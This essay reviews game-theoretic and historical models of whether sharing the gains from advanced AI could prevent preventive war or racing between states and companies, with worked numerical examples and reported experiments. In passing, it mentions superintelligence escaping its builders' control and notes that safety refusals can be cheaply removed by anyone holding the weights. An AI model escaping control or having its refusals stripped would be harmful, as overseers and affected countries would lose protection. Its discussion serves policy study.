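Suppose each year's pie is worth 1, and a benefit next year is worth 95 per cent of the same benefit today. All the pies together are then worth 20. A war would destroy a fifth of this value, and for now each side has an even chance of winning. Each could therefore expect 8 from a war. If they divided every pie equally, each would get 10, so both should prefer peace.

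Now suppose the leader's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent next year. It could then expect 14.4 from a war and would refuse to accept less, which would leave at most 5.6 for the rival. That is worth 5.32 today. Even if the leader also gave the rival the whole of this year's pie, the rival could count on only 6.32. By attacking now it can expect 8. (In the formula, the left side is 5.68 and the right side is 4.)

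The leader can't solve this by promising more. Suppose it signed a treaty giving the rival half of every future pie. Next year it could expect 14.4 from breaking the treaty and only 10 from keeping it. The rival knows this, so it ignores any part of the promise that the leader would later want to break. If the leader were on course for a decisive strategic advantage, it would soon be able to take almost everything with little loss to itself, so the rival could rely on hardly anything beyond this year's pie.

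In Powell's model, the rival can count only on the part of the future gains that the leader could not profitably take by force. That part may stay small however large the total becomes. Supporters of sharing hope that AI will bring enormous gains, with more than enough for everyone, but in the model such gains don't help by themselves.

### Objections to the condition

The leader could pay more in advance. In a later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell notes that bargaining becomes easier if the state that needs to pay can borrow or get outside help. In the example, the leader would have to add about 1.7 to this year's pie, and it might borrow that amount from third countries against its future AI income. But in the model the rival consumes each pie as it arrives, so nobody can take it back. A real government that saved the money or built factories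 with it might later have to defend those savings or factories against the leader.

The destructiveness of war limits the argument more seriously. If both states are very patient, the rival attacks only if the leader's chance of winning is about to rise by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the fraction of the pies that war would destroy. The rise must be more than 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the pies, and more than 50 points if it would destroy a third. A rise of more than 50 points is impossible if the two sides start with even chances. A nuclear war between the United States and China would probably destroy far more than a third, so in this model neither would start one to prevent a shift in power.

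However, a rival has less destructive ways to stop an AI project than all-out war. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that it might target data centres with cyberattacks or conventional weapons and expect the war to stay limited. They accept that the leading power might respond with nuclear weapons, but a government that expected to lose its independence for good might take that risk. Powell's condition therefore gives more reason to worry about sabotage and limited strikes than about all-out war, although a limited strike could lead to one.

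Powell also doubts that power often shifts as quickly as his condition requires. A state that sees itself falling behind can usually slow the shift by spending less on consumption and more on arms. He leaves open how many real conflicts the mechanism explains. A rival of the leading AI power could likewise spend more on its own AI or on nuclear missiles. That spending would protect it if the leader's output grew by 10 per cent a year, but perhaps not if it doubled every year, as in Davidson's more extreme cases.

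Some of the proposed bargains, such as paying China to close its AI programme, would themselves shift power. Powell discusses similar bargains over territory with military value, such as the Czechoslovak borderlands in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. He describes another of Fearon's models in which, surprisingly, the two sides never fight if each small concession shifts power only a little. The stronger side keeps asking for a little more, each time as much as the other will accept without fighting. They fight only if some concession causes a sudden jump in power, as giving up a mountain pass might.

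A country could probably give up its AI chips in small stages in this way. But if AI research becomes self-sustaining at some level of capability, giving up the last chance of reaching that level would be like giving up the mountain pass. The government might also not know what that level was.

### Why elites shared the vote

Elites inside countries have faced a similar problem. During the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the ruling classes of most Western societies gave the vote to poorer people, who generally used it to raise taxes and redistribute wealth. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did The West Extend The Franchise?*, argue that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. But that fear alone doesn't explain why they shared power instead of simply paying the poor.

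Their answer is that the poor could threaten a revolution only at certain times, for instance when a crisis had brought them together. An elite could buy peace with higher wages or poor relief, but it would have little reason to continue after the danger passed. Once the poor had the vote, they could set taxes themselves and no longer had to rely on the elite's promises.

Daron Acemoglu made the more general point in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). The economist Ronald Coase had shown that if people can bargain freely and courts enforce their contracts, they will tend to reach an efficient outcome regardless of who starts with the legal rights. Acemoglu argued that political bargains often fail because the state normally enforces contracts, and whoever controls the state can refuse to enforce one against themselves.

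A rival's power to stop an AI leader is temporary, like the power of a revolutionary crowd. If the comparison holds, a transfer of power can be credible even when a promise of income is not. Suppose, in the example from Powell's model, that the leader shared enough defensive technology to limit its own chance of winning a war next year to 60 per cent instead of 90. It could then expect only 9.6 from a war, but 10 from a treaty that gave the rival half of every pie. The rival could believe the same treaty it would have dismissed before, because the leader would gain more by keeping it than by fighting.

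But votes gave the poor power only because soldiers, judges and tax collectors obeyed elected governments. Powell similarly argues that a few seats in a legislature can shift a great deal of power, but only if strong institutions give the majority its privileges. No institution that strong has authority over the United States and China. A Chinese vote on the board of an American AI project would, like a dividend, depend on American willingness to respect it. The closest equivalent to the franchise would be something useful that works without the leader's permission, such as missile defences, model weights or chips on the rival's own soil.

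New voters also usually outnumbered the elite, whereas most sharing schemes would give a rival a minority stake. And elites have sometimes taken power back. Acemoglu and Robinson's later work, which Powell summarises, explains how the same commitment problem can lead to coups. A democratic government would like to promise the rich low taxes to prevent a coup, but the rich don't believe the promise and overthrow the government while they can.

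Historians and economists also disagree about why elites widened the vote. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?*, argue that much of the British elite gained from widening it, because politicians with more voters to please had to offer public services such as clean water instead of favours to a few. If they are right, the wider vote is weaker evidence that fear makes people share power.

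The largest difference is what the giver risks. A rich landowner who accepted a wider vote could expect higher taxes, but a state that gave its rival advanced AI or weapons might be helping it win a war. The rival would then have its own commitment problem, because it couldn't prove that it would never use its new strength against the country that provided it. This is one reason to prefer sharing technology that is mainly useful for defence.

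### Can a leader prove that it will show restraint?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not engage in "trampling", their term for using powerful AI to threaten a rival's survival. A promise not to trample is narrower than what most sharing schemes require, because a leader could keep it and still stop paying its rivals. If rivals would find even that promise hard to believe, they would have more reason to doubt a promise of permanent income.

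The case rests on two main obstacles to a binding promise. The power-shift problem is that good behaviour today is little evidence of what the United States would do once nobody could resist it, and a penalty that looks severe today might then look trivial. The type-shift problem is that the people in charge may change, or may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach, so even a rival that completely trusts the current president could fear the next one.

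Even a small chance that a restrained leader will turn aggressive can cause a war. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival attacks if it puts this probability above *c*/*V_B*, where *c* is the rival's loss from a war and *V_B* is its loss from being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the rival attacks when it puts the probability above 10 per cent.

A government can try to show its intentions by spending money it cannot recover, which economists call a sunk cost. This signal works only if a restrained leader is willing to spend more than an aggressive one. Patell and Guest find the opposite. Suppose a war would cost the leader 100, and an aggressive leader would gain 500 from dominating its rival. A restrained leader would spend up to 100 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would spend up to 600, because peace now would also preserve its chance to dominate later, so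 it would be willing to match anything the restrained leader spent.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to win a rival's trust with generous payments. The money might still be worth having, but it wouldn't show that the leader was friendly. Spreading the payments over many years wouldn't help if the leader had to make them regardless of how it behaved, because an aggressive leader would accept that cost too.

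A penalty that falls only on a leading country that breaks its promise works better in principle, because it changes what that country wants to do later. The usual penalty is damage to a government's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained from it, and a dominant country might not care much what others thought. The penalty would have to be at least as large as the gain from domination. Patell and Guest think reputation would help, since most leaders would probably rather run an admired country than a tyrannical empire, but they doubt it would be enough alone.

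The leader could instead place something valuable in escrow with a third party, which would return it only if the leader kept its word. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising signals because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the leader. The deposit could in principle be as large as necessary. They discuss escrow as security for a promise not to attack, but it could also secure a promise to pay if the rival received the deposit when payments stopped.

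The parties would have to decide when to return the deposit. If the leader got it back after ten years, it could wait ten years and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest depositing AI chips in a country where the United States has little control, much like Bostrom's data centres abroad. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, so nobody would need to return them.

Setting the size of the deposit is just as difficult. A trillion dollars is a lot of money now but might be only a few weeks' growth for an economy transformed by AI. The deposit could grow with the economy, but the leader would then have to keep adding to it while becoming stronger and having less reason to do so. Patell and Guest mention, as a speculative alternative, depositing things that AI could not make more abundant, such as treasured historical objects. But a government seems unlikely to give up world domination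 to recover such an object, even the original Declaration of Independence.

A dominant leader might also take the deposit back by force. The holder could reduce this risk by destroying the deposit as soon as an attack began. The leader would then have to strike its rival and the holder at the same time, which would be harder than attacking the rival alone. Escrow would therefore give the rival some security, but it would help least against a leader with the overwhelming advantage that the rival feared.

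Congress could make it harder for a president to attack without its approval. Presidents of both parties have ordered air strikes without that approval, including against Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025. One bill, introduced in 2014 but never passed, would have covered combat operations lasting more than a week by members of the armed forces. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end in a day, so a new law would need broader wording. A later Congress could also repeal it.

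AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that describe how their models should behave. If the models reliably refused to help with an attack on another country, their government would find it much harder to carry one out. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with the weights can remove such a refusal for little money. A model might also help with innocent scientific research that later led to a weapon, or help build a successor that did not refuse.

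Patell and Guest also consider "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. A simpler version would be a missile that disables itself when it enters another country's airspace. The rival would have to check that the leader could not remove these restrictions and had no other weapons that could do the same job. It would also have to trust the sensors, since the leader might cause them to register a false attack.

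Alternatively, an automatic mechanism could lock or destroy the leader's key assets if the leader attacked. The nearest precedent is a legal one, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned without facing a veto. But Russia and China refused to recognise them, and the mechanism could not make such powerful states comply.

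Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that does not know how strong the leader will become. The rival may doubt that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States would get one first, or that the United States would use it to dominate others. If it puts these chances at 50, 50 and 30 per cent, the combined chance of domination is 7.5 per cent, below the 10 per cent that would trigger an attack in the earlier example. If the first two became certain, the chance would rise to 30 per cent and the rival would attack.

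A modest reassurance could therefore prevent a war while the outcome is in doubt. It may also need to last only for a limited time if the rival expects to catch up. This describes 2026 better than Powell's model does, since no government can be sure where AI research will lead. But the doubt may disappear just as the leader pulls ahead. A rival that accepted weak assurances because it thought domination was unlikely would then have reason to reconsider them, and it might have only a short time to act.

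### Forgoing superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman would avoid the problem by not building superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. People who want the United States to race for it assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions make racing self-defeating. Rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. If the builders lost control of a system strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces, it would endanger their own country too. If they kept control, whoever ran it could probably overpower the country's democratic institutions.

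They call the situation a trust dilemma. Each state would most like both sides to hold back, and would race only if it expected the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would rather race whatever the other did. States in a trust dilemma therefore need only reassure each other, while states in a prisoner's dilemma need someone to punish cheating.

Whether AI is a trust dilemma depends on what governments expect to happen if they win the race. If the American government thinks a superintelligence it built would probably escape control or destroy democracy, it should prefer mutual restraint. If it thinks it could control the system and keep its institutions intact, it has a reason to cheat on any agreement. Katzke and Futerman make a good case that the risks and the military benefits rise together, but a confident government could accept their argument and still think the risks are low.

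### Deterring a breakaway

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang would rely on threats instead of promises. They argue that if one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. Every state would know this, so each would hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

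Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later wrote that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility that states could build such trust deliberately. They also note that researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is. They place Hendrycks and his colleagues at the high end and a 2025 article by Burdette and colleagues, on why AI probably won't cause the next big war, at the low end.

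Visible preparations make deterrence easier. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that large and rapid shifts in power usually come from a government's decision to arm itself, for example with nuclear weapons. If its rival can see the preparations and would attack to stop them, the government may decide not to start. The danger is greater when the rival can't tell what is happening. Even if a rival can see a giant data centre from space, it can't see a better algorithm running inside.

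Deterrence also requires rivals to decide what they are trying to deter. Much of the growth in AI comes from companies serving ordinary customers, and a government could not realistically bomb every data centre that adds to a competitor's wealth. But if it waited for clear proof of a bid for dominance, it might act too late to stop it.

A threat can also become expensive to maintain. Powell shows that a state may choose to fight even if it could deter its enemy indefinitely, because it might prefer the cost of one war to paying for deterrence every year. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of permanent readiness might drive the United States to war or "into some form of dictatorial government". He did not attack, but his letter shows that a balance of threats can look unstable even to the stronger side.

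Hendrycks and his colleagues propose deterrence to prevent dominance, but it could also make a promise to share more credible. If a rival could reliably disable the leader's data centres, the leader would lose a great deal by breaking its promises. In Powell's terms, the leader would have less to gain by force next year, so it could offer more this year. If it hardened its data centres against attack, its promise to share would become less credible.

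### Slowing the pace

Others would let AI advance but limit its speed, as several people, including Anthropic's Amodei, called for in 2026. Powell's condition gives a reason why this might help. In the earlier example, bargaining failed because the leader's chance of winning rose by 40 points in a single year. If the same rise took ten years, the left side of the formula would be about 0.2 in the first year, against savings of 4 from avoiding war. The leader could then give the rival enough of each year's pie to keep it from going to war, and both would have reason to keep the deal.

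The rival would still end up weaker after ten years, and it might accept this only if it was well paid along the way. Sharing returns is therefore more useful in a slower transition, because in a fast one the payments come too late. A slower transition would also give the rival time to build defences or catch up, which could keep the leader's chance of winning below 90 per cent.

### Limits need trust too

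A promise to stop or slow down is also a promise about the future, so the commitment problem applies to restraint as well as to sharing. A leading country could sign a pause and continue in secret, or keep to it for two years and restart under a new president. Each side would have to know whether the other was complying, and would want some way to respond if it wasn't.

Patell and Guest explain that a rival could rely on limits to what the leader's AI can do only if it could verify that the advanced systems it knew of lacked the dangerous abilities and that there were no others. Checking the known systems would require methods that researchers have only begun to develop, and the leader would want to hide details that could help competitors. To rule out secret systems, inspectors might have to track most of the leader's advanced chips. An agreement to stop training large models would avoid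 some of the testing, but inspectors would still have to find any hidden data centres.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They argue that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy, and that arms control has historically worked best under these conditions. That was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now, because the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to millions of customers and use the same models to develop the next ones. Inspectors at one of their data centres would find the same kinds of chips whether the company was answering customers' questions or training its next model.

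A pause on AI development needs stronger verification the faster a cheater could gain a decisive advantage. If a secret project needed five years to produce one and inspectors found it after two, other countries would have three years to react. If it needed only three months, even good inspectors might find it too late. Compounding growth makes a leader's promise to pay hard to believe, and it also makes breaking a pause more dangerous.

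A rival is usually worse off when the leader breaks a promise to share returns than when it breaks a pause. Under a pause, neither side's systems are supposed to improve, so a rival that catches the leader cheating early still has most of the strength it had when it signed. A sharing agreement lets the leader keep growing, so by the time it stops paying, the rival may be too weak to respond.

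## Whether a share in the winnings slows the race

Bostrom accepts that rivals may keep racing even if they trust the leader to honour their shares. Researchers have studied such races mainly through mathematical models, most of them about companies, and through a few experiments. In the models, sharing the prize can make a race much slower or safer, but the effect depends on how much of the loser's fear is about money.

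### Why racing makes developers careless

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model called *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build a transformative AI system, and each has a capability that reflects its talent and money. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system will not cause a disaster. Caution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

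If the winner's system causes a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, a measure of how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. A team does not mind who wins if its enmity is 0 and thinks losing is as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next team by *D*. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − *D*. The follower would then expect a payoff of about *s* − *D*, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. It therefore prefers to overtake whenever *s* is greater than *D*/*e*, so the leader can't afford to be any safer than that:

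*safety = D / e, up to a maximum of 1*

With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. A smaller lead or greater enmity makes the race more dangerous.

### What a pledge to share changes

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a promise by the winner to give a share of the prize, *t*, to good causes. They also added a "donation enmity", *w*, which measures how bad a team considers this use of the money compared with a disaster. It is 0 if the team values the donations as much as keeping the prize, and 1 if it thinks they are worthless. The pledge makes winning slightly less attractive and losing much less unattractive, so the teams behave as if their enmity had fallen:

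*effective enmity = e(1 − t) / (1 − tw)*

If the winner pledges half the prize and donation enmity is 0.2, an enmity of 0.8 falls to about 0.44. With the same lead of 0.4, safety rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the chance of disaster drops from 50 to 10 per cent. The leader's expected payoff also rises, from 0.5 to 0.81, because it gives up a little of the prize's value and is much more likely to avoid losing everything.

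A small pledge has much less effect. In O'Keefe and colleagues' worked example of their windfall clause, the company paid just under a tenth of its profit. With *t* at 0.1, safety in the race would rise only from 0.5 to 0.54.

Bova and colleagues find that companies would often gain by signing the clause. In their main example, two companies with an enmity of 0.5 don't yet know which of them will be ahead. Both would gain from pledging the entire prize as long as donation enmity was no higher than about 0.4. They would accept a higher donation enmity if the race had more competitors or greater enmity, because they would have more to gain from making it safe. The clause would take effect only if every competitor signed, so no company would have to give up profits alone.

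Once the companies know their positions, the leader can often still gain from a pledge. It would prefer the smallest pledge that makes the race completely safe, which is about 56 per cent of the prize in the example with a lead of 0.4. But a leader whose lead is at least as large as its rivals' enmity can already be completely safe without a pledge, so it would gain nothing from signing, even though it might be the leader that other countries fear most.

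Bova and colleagues also argue that the pledge is credible, because companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning their positions in the race. This shows only that they would stay in the pledge during the race. Once a company has won without a disaster, the pledge has served its purpose, and paying would only cost the winner money.

Doubt about payment weakens the pledge from the start. If both teams in the earlier example thought the winner had an even chance of keeping its promise, a pledge of half the prize would influence them no more than a guaranteed quarter. Safety would then be 0.63 instead of 0.9.

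### Losers who fear the winner's power

The formula also assumes that the winner can divide the prize and that recipients can exchange their share for whatever they want. This is reasonable for profits. Bova and colleagues write that the prize could also be economic power, but a winner that pledged half its power would be offering far more than a windfall clause does.

States that race for advanced AI may care more about power than profit. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosopher Dung (2025) says the main supposed benefit of racing is limiting the risk that an adversary gains a decisive strategic advantage. He opposes racing, partly because he doubts that the winner would necessarily gain one.

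The race formula can show how much fear of a rival's power matters. Suppose 0.5 of the loser's 0.8 enmity is fear of what the winner could do to it, and the other 0.3 is about lost income. If the pledge of half the prize leaves the fear unchanged and reduces the rest in the usual proportion, from 0.3 to about 0.17, effective enmity is 0.67. Safety then rises from 0.5 to only 0.6, compared with 0.9 when the pledge reduced the whole 0.8 in that proportion. Even if the winner gave away the entire prize, safety could not exceed 0.8.

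These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much of one government's hostility to another's AI programme is about money. But they show why the same pledge could work well between two companies and badly between two nuclear powers. To reduce the remaining 0.5, the leader would have to share something that made it less able to harm the loser, such as defensive technology or a veto.

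Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about sharing from a more alarming model. Two players each decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence. Waiting would normally protect a player from its own mistakes, but if a failed system ruins everyone, a player that waits can still be ruined by its rival's mistake. If the rival's system works, the player that waited loses the race. Ruin is equally bad whichever player deploys first, so it does not affect the decision. Players may then deploy even when they expect the result to be worse than nothing. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region".

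According to Tan, making the catastrophe larger widens this region rather than deterring the players. Giving the loser a large enough share of the prize would eliminate the region, as would making the developer liable for twice the cost of ruin. The result relies on the assumption that waiting does not make the rival's system safer. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, the leader can be more careful when the follower is less hostile.

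Tan also assumes that, without sharing, the loser gets almost nothing, because the winner dominates it militarily and economically and effectively ends its sovereignty. Sharing would therefore remove the reason to race only if the loser accepted money in place of independence.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the effect of competition. The paper models three equal laboratories during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A slower laboratory has more time for safety research before it reaches each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of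 all three.

One laboratory wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chances without guaranteeing that it wins. A one-year lead over a rival makes its odds against that rival 2.5 times as good. In the main case, the three racing laboratories finish in 18 months. A rule that set the same pace for all of them, chosen to maximise their combined payoff, would lengthen this to 69 months.

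The difference comes from the contest for the prize and from what Gan calls the hazard externality, which is that each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its speed creates because the other two bear the rest. If the probability of catastrophe during the race is 75 per cent, the common rule reduces it to about 6 per cent. Removing the contest alone reduces it to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction the common rule achieves.

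The contest seems less important if the laboratories first have to count all the danger they create. That change alone reduces the probability of catastrophe to 33 per cent, and removing the contest as well closes the last 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces strengthen each other. A laboratory that ignores most of the danger will take more risk for the same prize. Gan repeats the calculation for a race with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe:

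| | Race with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe | Race with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 6 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Part of the gap closed by removing the contest first | 91 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Part of the gap closed by removing the contest second | 39 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Average of the two orders | 65 per cent | 44 per cent |

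The inputs are judgements about a scenario. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 25 per cent comes from another group's forecast. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories use half their computing power for capability research. This partly builds in the conclusion that the contest matters a great deal, because the model produces such fast racing only when the contest is strong.

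Gan models a contest between companies and does not include a payment from the winner to the losers, but the effect of such a payment can be worked out from the payoffs. If the three laboratories agreed to split half the prize equally, they would be competing only for the other half. When Gan halves the contested prize and keeps everything else the same, the laboratories cut capability research from 50 per cent of their computing power to about 8 per cent, the takeoff period lengthens from 18 months to about 29, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 49 per cent.

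If the companies split the whole prize equally, they would have nothing left to compete for. The takeoff period would then last 55 months, with a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe. Sharing can therefore slow companies a great deal in this model, but only an equal split of the whole prize comes close to matching the common rule. The windfall clause and minority shareholdings would both leave the winner with much more than an equal share.

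Persuading only one competitor to slow down achieves much less than the common rule. If one of the three laboratories adopted the rule's pace, the other two would cut the share of their computing power used for capability research only from 50 per cent to 35. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as under the common rule. A leader that paid one rival to stop would have the same problem if other rivals kept going.

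Sharing the technology would slow the laboratories more than sharing the money would. If every laboratory immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead of the others. Each would also have to take into account all the danger its research created, because a discovery would move all three forward. In Gan's model, they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies would publish late or keep some results secret, and the model leaves out foreign rivals, who could also use the discoveries. Sharing the technology is a form of power-sharing, which the leader has the most reason to resist.

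### When everyone would stop if the others did

Money may do less to slow a race that the competitors already want to end. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) explains when this situation arises. Two companies advance a technology, and each advance may cause a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. Either company can stop for good and still profit from what it has already built. If the risk is low compared with the extra profit from advancing, each company keeps advancing whatever the other does. If the risk is high enough, each prefers to stop only if its rival also stops. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma between states has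 much the same structure.

If each company can see immediately when the other stops, both stop before the danger exceeds a definite limit. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster, because a company that stops first falls behind before its rival can respond. They also always race to disaster when each thinks it likely enough that the other is irrational and will never stop.

Faster detection does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of trust it can lead each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped, which destroys an agreement to stop early. That agreement becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that teams often take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. It may therefore be safer for governments to reveal whether they have stopped than how far they have got.

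Sharing profits could still help in the model, because a company that had to share the extra profit from advancing would gain less by continuing. Both companies might then want to stop sooner. Once they did, each would mainly need a way to check whether the other had stopped and a reason to believe that it would. A government that already wanted to pause would gain more from inspections than from a larger dividend.

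### Races played by people and language models

Experiments could test whether people race less when the loser gets a share, but the main ones so far have kept the division of the prize fixed. They developed from evolutionary models, in which players copy strategies that have done well for others. Han, Pereira and colleagues studied one such model in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), in which unsafe development is faster but may cause a setback that destroys the developer's own gains.

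If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and the final prize is very large, unsafe behaviour spreads unless the risk of a setback is above about 78 per cent. But whenever the risk is above 33 per cent, everyone would do better if they all developed safely. Han and colleagues tested whether competitors could prevent unsafe behaviour between these two levels by slowing unsafe developers or helping safe ones. Punishment sometimes worked but could also suppress useful innovation, while rewards could make development both safe and faster.

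In the model, developers share the prize only if they finish at the same time. Under the same equations, if two developers always split a very large prize equally, safe behaviour would spread throughout the range from 33 to 78 per cent. An unsafe developer could no longer take the whole prize by finishing first, but it would still risk losing its half.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), about 340 participants recruited online completed a similar game in pairs, each playing a company. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and the two split the points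 only if they were level.

Players who won or tied could lose all their earnings, and the risk rose with how often they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on their group. The researchers compared the 60 and 90 per cent groups, as planned, and found no significant difference in how often they chose unsafe development. Players' general willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices either.

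Players responded more to each other's choices. After a rival's unsafe choice, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were more than twice as high. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was statistically significant only in the analysis that included players' first choices. When a player's own last choice had been unsafe, the estimated effect of being behind was in the opposite direction. The researchers had not planned these analyses, and they caution against reading the results as cause and effect.

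In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, with the same prize for the winner. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 5 did so 33 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite did so 83 per cent of the time. The human players chose it 56 per cent of the time.

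These differences may be weak evidence about strategy, because a language model can give a valid answer without following the game. When Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Changing the story around the same rules could also shift how often it chose unsafe development by up to 34 percentage points.

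Neither experiment guaranteed the loser part of the prize. A direct test would keep the 100-point prize but give the loser 10 points in some games and 40 in others. If players copied each other's caution as readily as they copied risks, a share that reassured one player might also make the other more cautious. The result would still apply only to points. Testing fear of the winner's power would require a second stage in which the winner chooses whether to pay the loser or take away the loser's earnings.

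### Who rules after the race

The race models also lack such a second stage. In the Armstrong and Gan models, the game ends when the players receive their payoffs, so the winner never decides whether to keep its promise. The two companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep earning profits after they stop, but neither can use its lead to seize the other's business. Tan represents domination by giving the loser a payoff close to zero, but treats a share of the prize as adequate compensation for its loss.

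This omission affects how dangerous a large lead looks. In the Armstrong model, a leader that is far enough ahead can be completely safe without sharing anything. In Powell's model of war, a state that will soon be far ahead gives its rival a reason to attack now. Both can be right, because the Armstrong model is about accidents and Powell's is about what one state could later do to another.

A policy can therefore reduce one danger while increasing the other. If a rival slows its own AI programme in return for a share of the profits, the leader has less need to cut corners and a catastrophic accident becomes less likely. But the leader also gets further ahead, which makes the commitment problem worse.

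## Whether income from a rival's growth preserves security

Even if sharing the winnings slows the race, it may not keep the loser safe afterwards. The following two-country example uses invented numbers and assumes at first that the leader always pays.

### A fifth of the leader's output

Country A produces 100 units a year and grows by 25 per cent a year. Country B produces 80 and grows by 3 per cent. After 20 years B is 80 per cent richer than it was, but it produces 1.7 per cent as much as A, down from 80 per cent.

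Now suppose A gives B a fifth of its output every year, and B spends the money without making its own economy grow any faster:

| Year | A's output | B's own output | B's own output compared with A's | B's income, with the payment, compared with what A keeps | A's payment as a multiple of B's own output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 80 per cent | 125 per cent | 0.25 |
| 5 | 305 | 93 | 30 per cent | 63 per cent | 0.66 |
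| 10 | 931 | 108 | 12 per cent | 39 per cent | 1.7 |
| 15 | 2,842 | 125 | 4.4 per cent | 30 per cent | 4.6 |
| 20 | 8,674 | 144 | 1.7 per cent | 27 per cent | 12 |

The payments make an enormous difference. B's income after 20 years is 1,879, about 13 times what it produces itself, and the ratio between the two countries is no longer heading for zero. If *A* and *B* are the two countries' outputs and A pays a share *s*, the ratio of B's income to what A keeps is:

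*(B/A + s) / (1 − s)*

If A pays B a share *s* of its output, the ratio of B's income to A's after the transfer tends to *s*/(1 − *s*) as A outgrows B and *B/A* shrinks towards zero. That limit is 25 per cent when *s* is a fifth. To keep B's income at 80 per cent of A's permanently, A would have to pay B about 44 per cent of its output.

The schemes described so far share profits, which are much smaller than output. Suppose B owns 20 per cent of the shares in all of A's companies, and their profits are 30 per cent of A's output. If the companies pay out all their profits, B receives 6 per cent of A's output. After 20 years, B's income is about 8 per cent of what A keeps, and the ratio then falls towards 6 per cent.

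These ratios determine how hard it would be for B to defend itself. If A spends 3 per cent of its income on its armed forces in year 20, B can match that spending with 11 per cent of its own income when it receives a fifth of A's output. This would be a heavy burden, but countries have carried similar ones. With the shares, B would need to spend 37 per cent. With no payments at all, A's military budget would be nearly twice B's entire output.

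### When the payments stop

If A stops paying in year 20, B's income immediately falls by 92 per cent, to 1.7 per cent of A's output. B would keep any weapons and factories it had already bought, but it might not be able to afford to run them.

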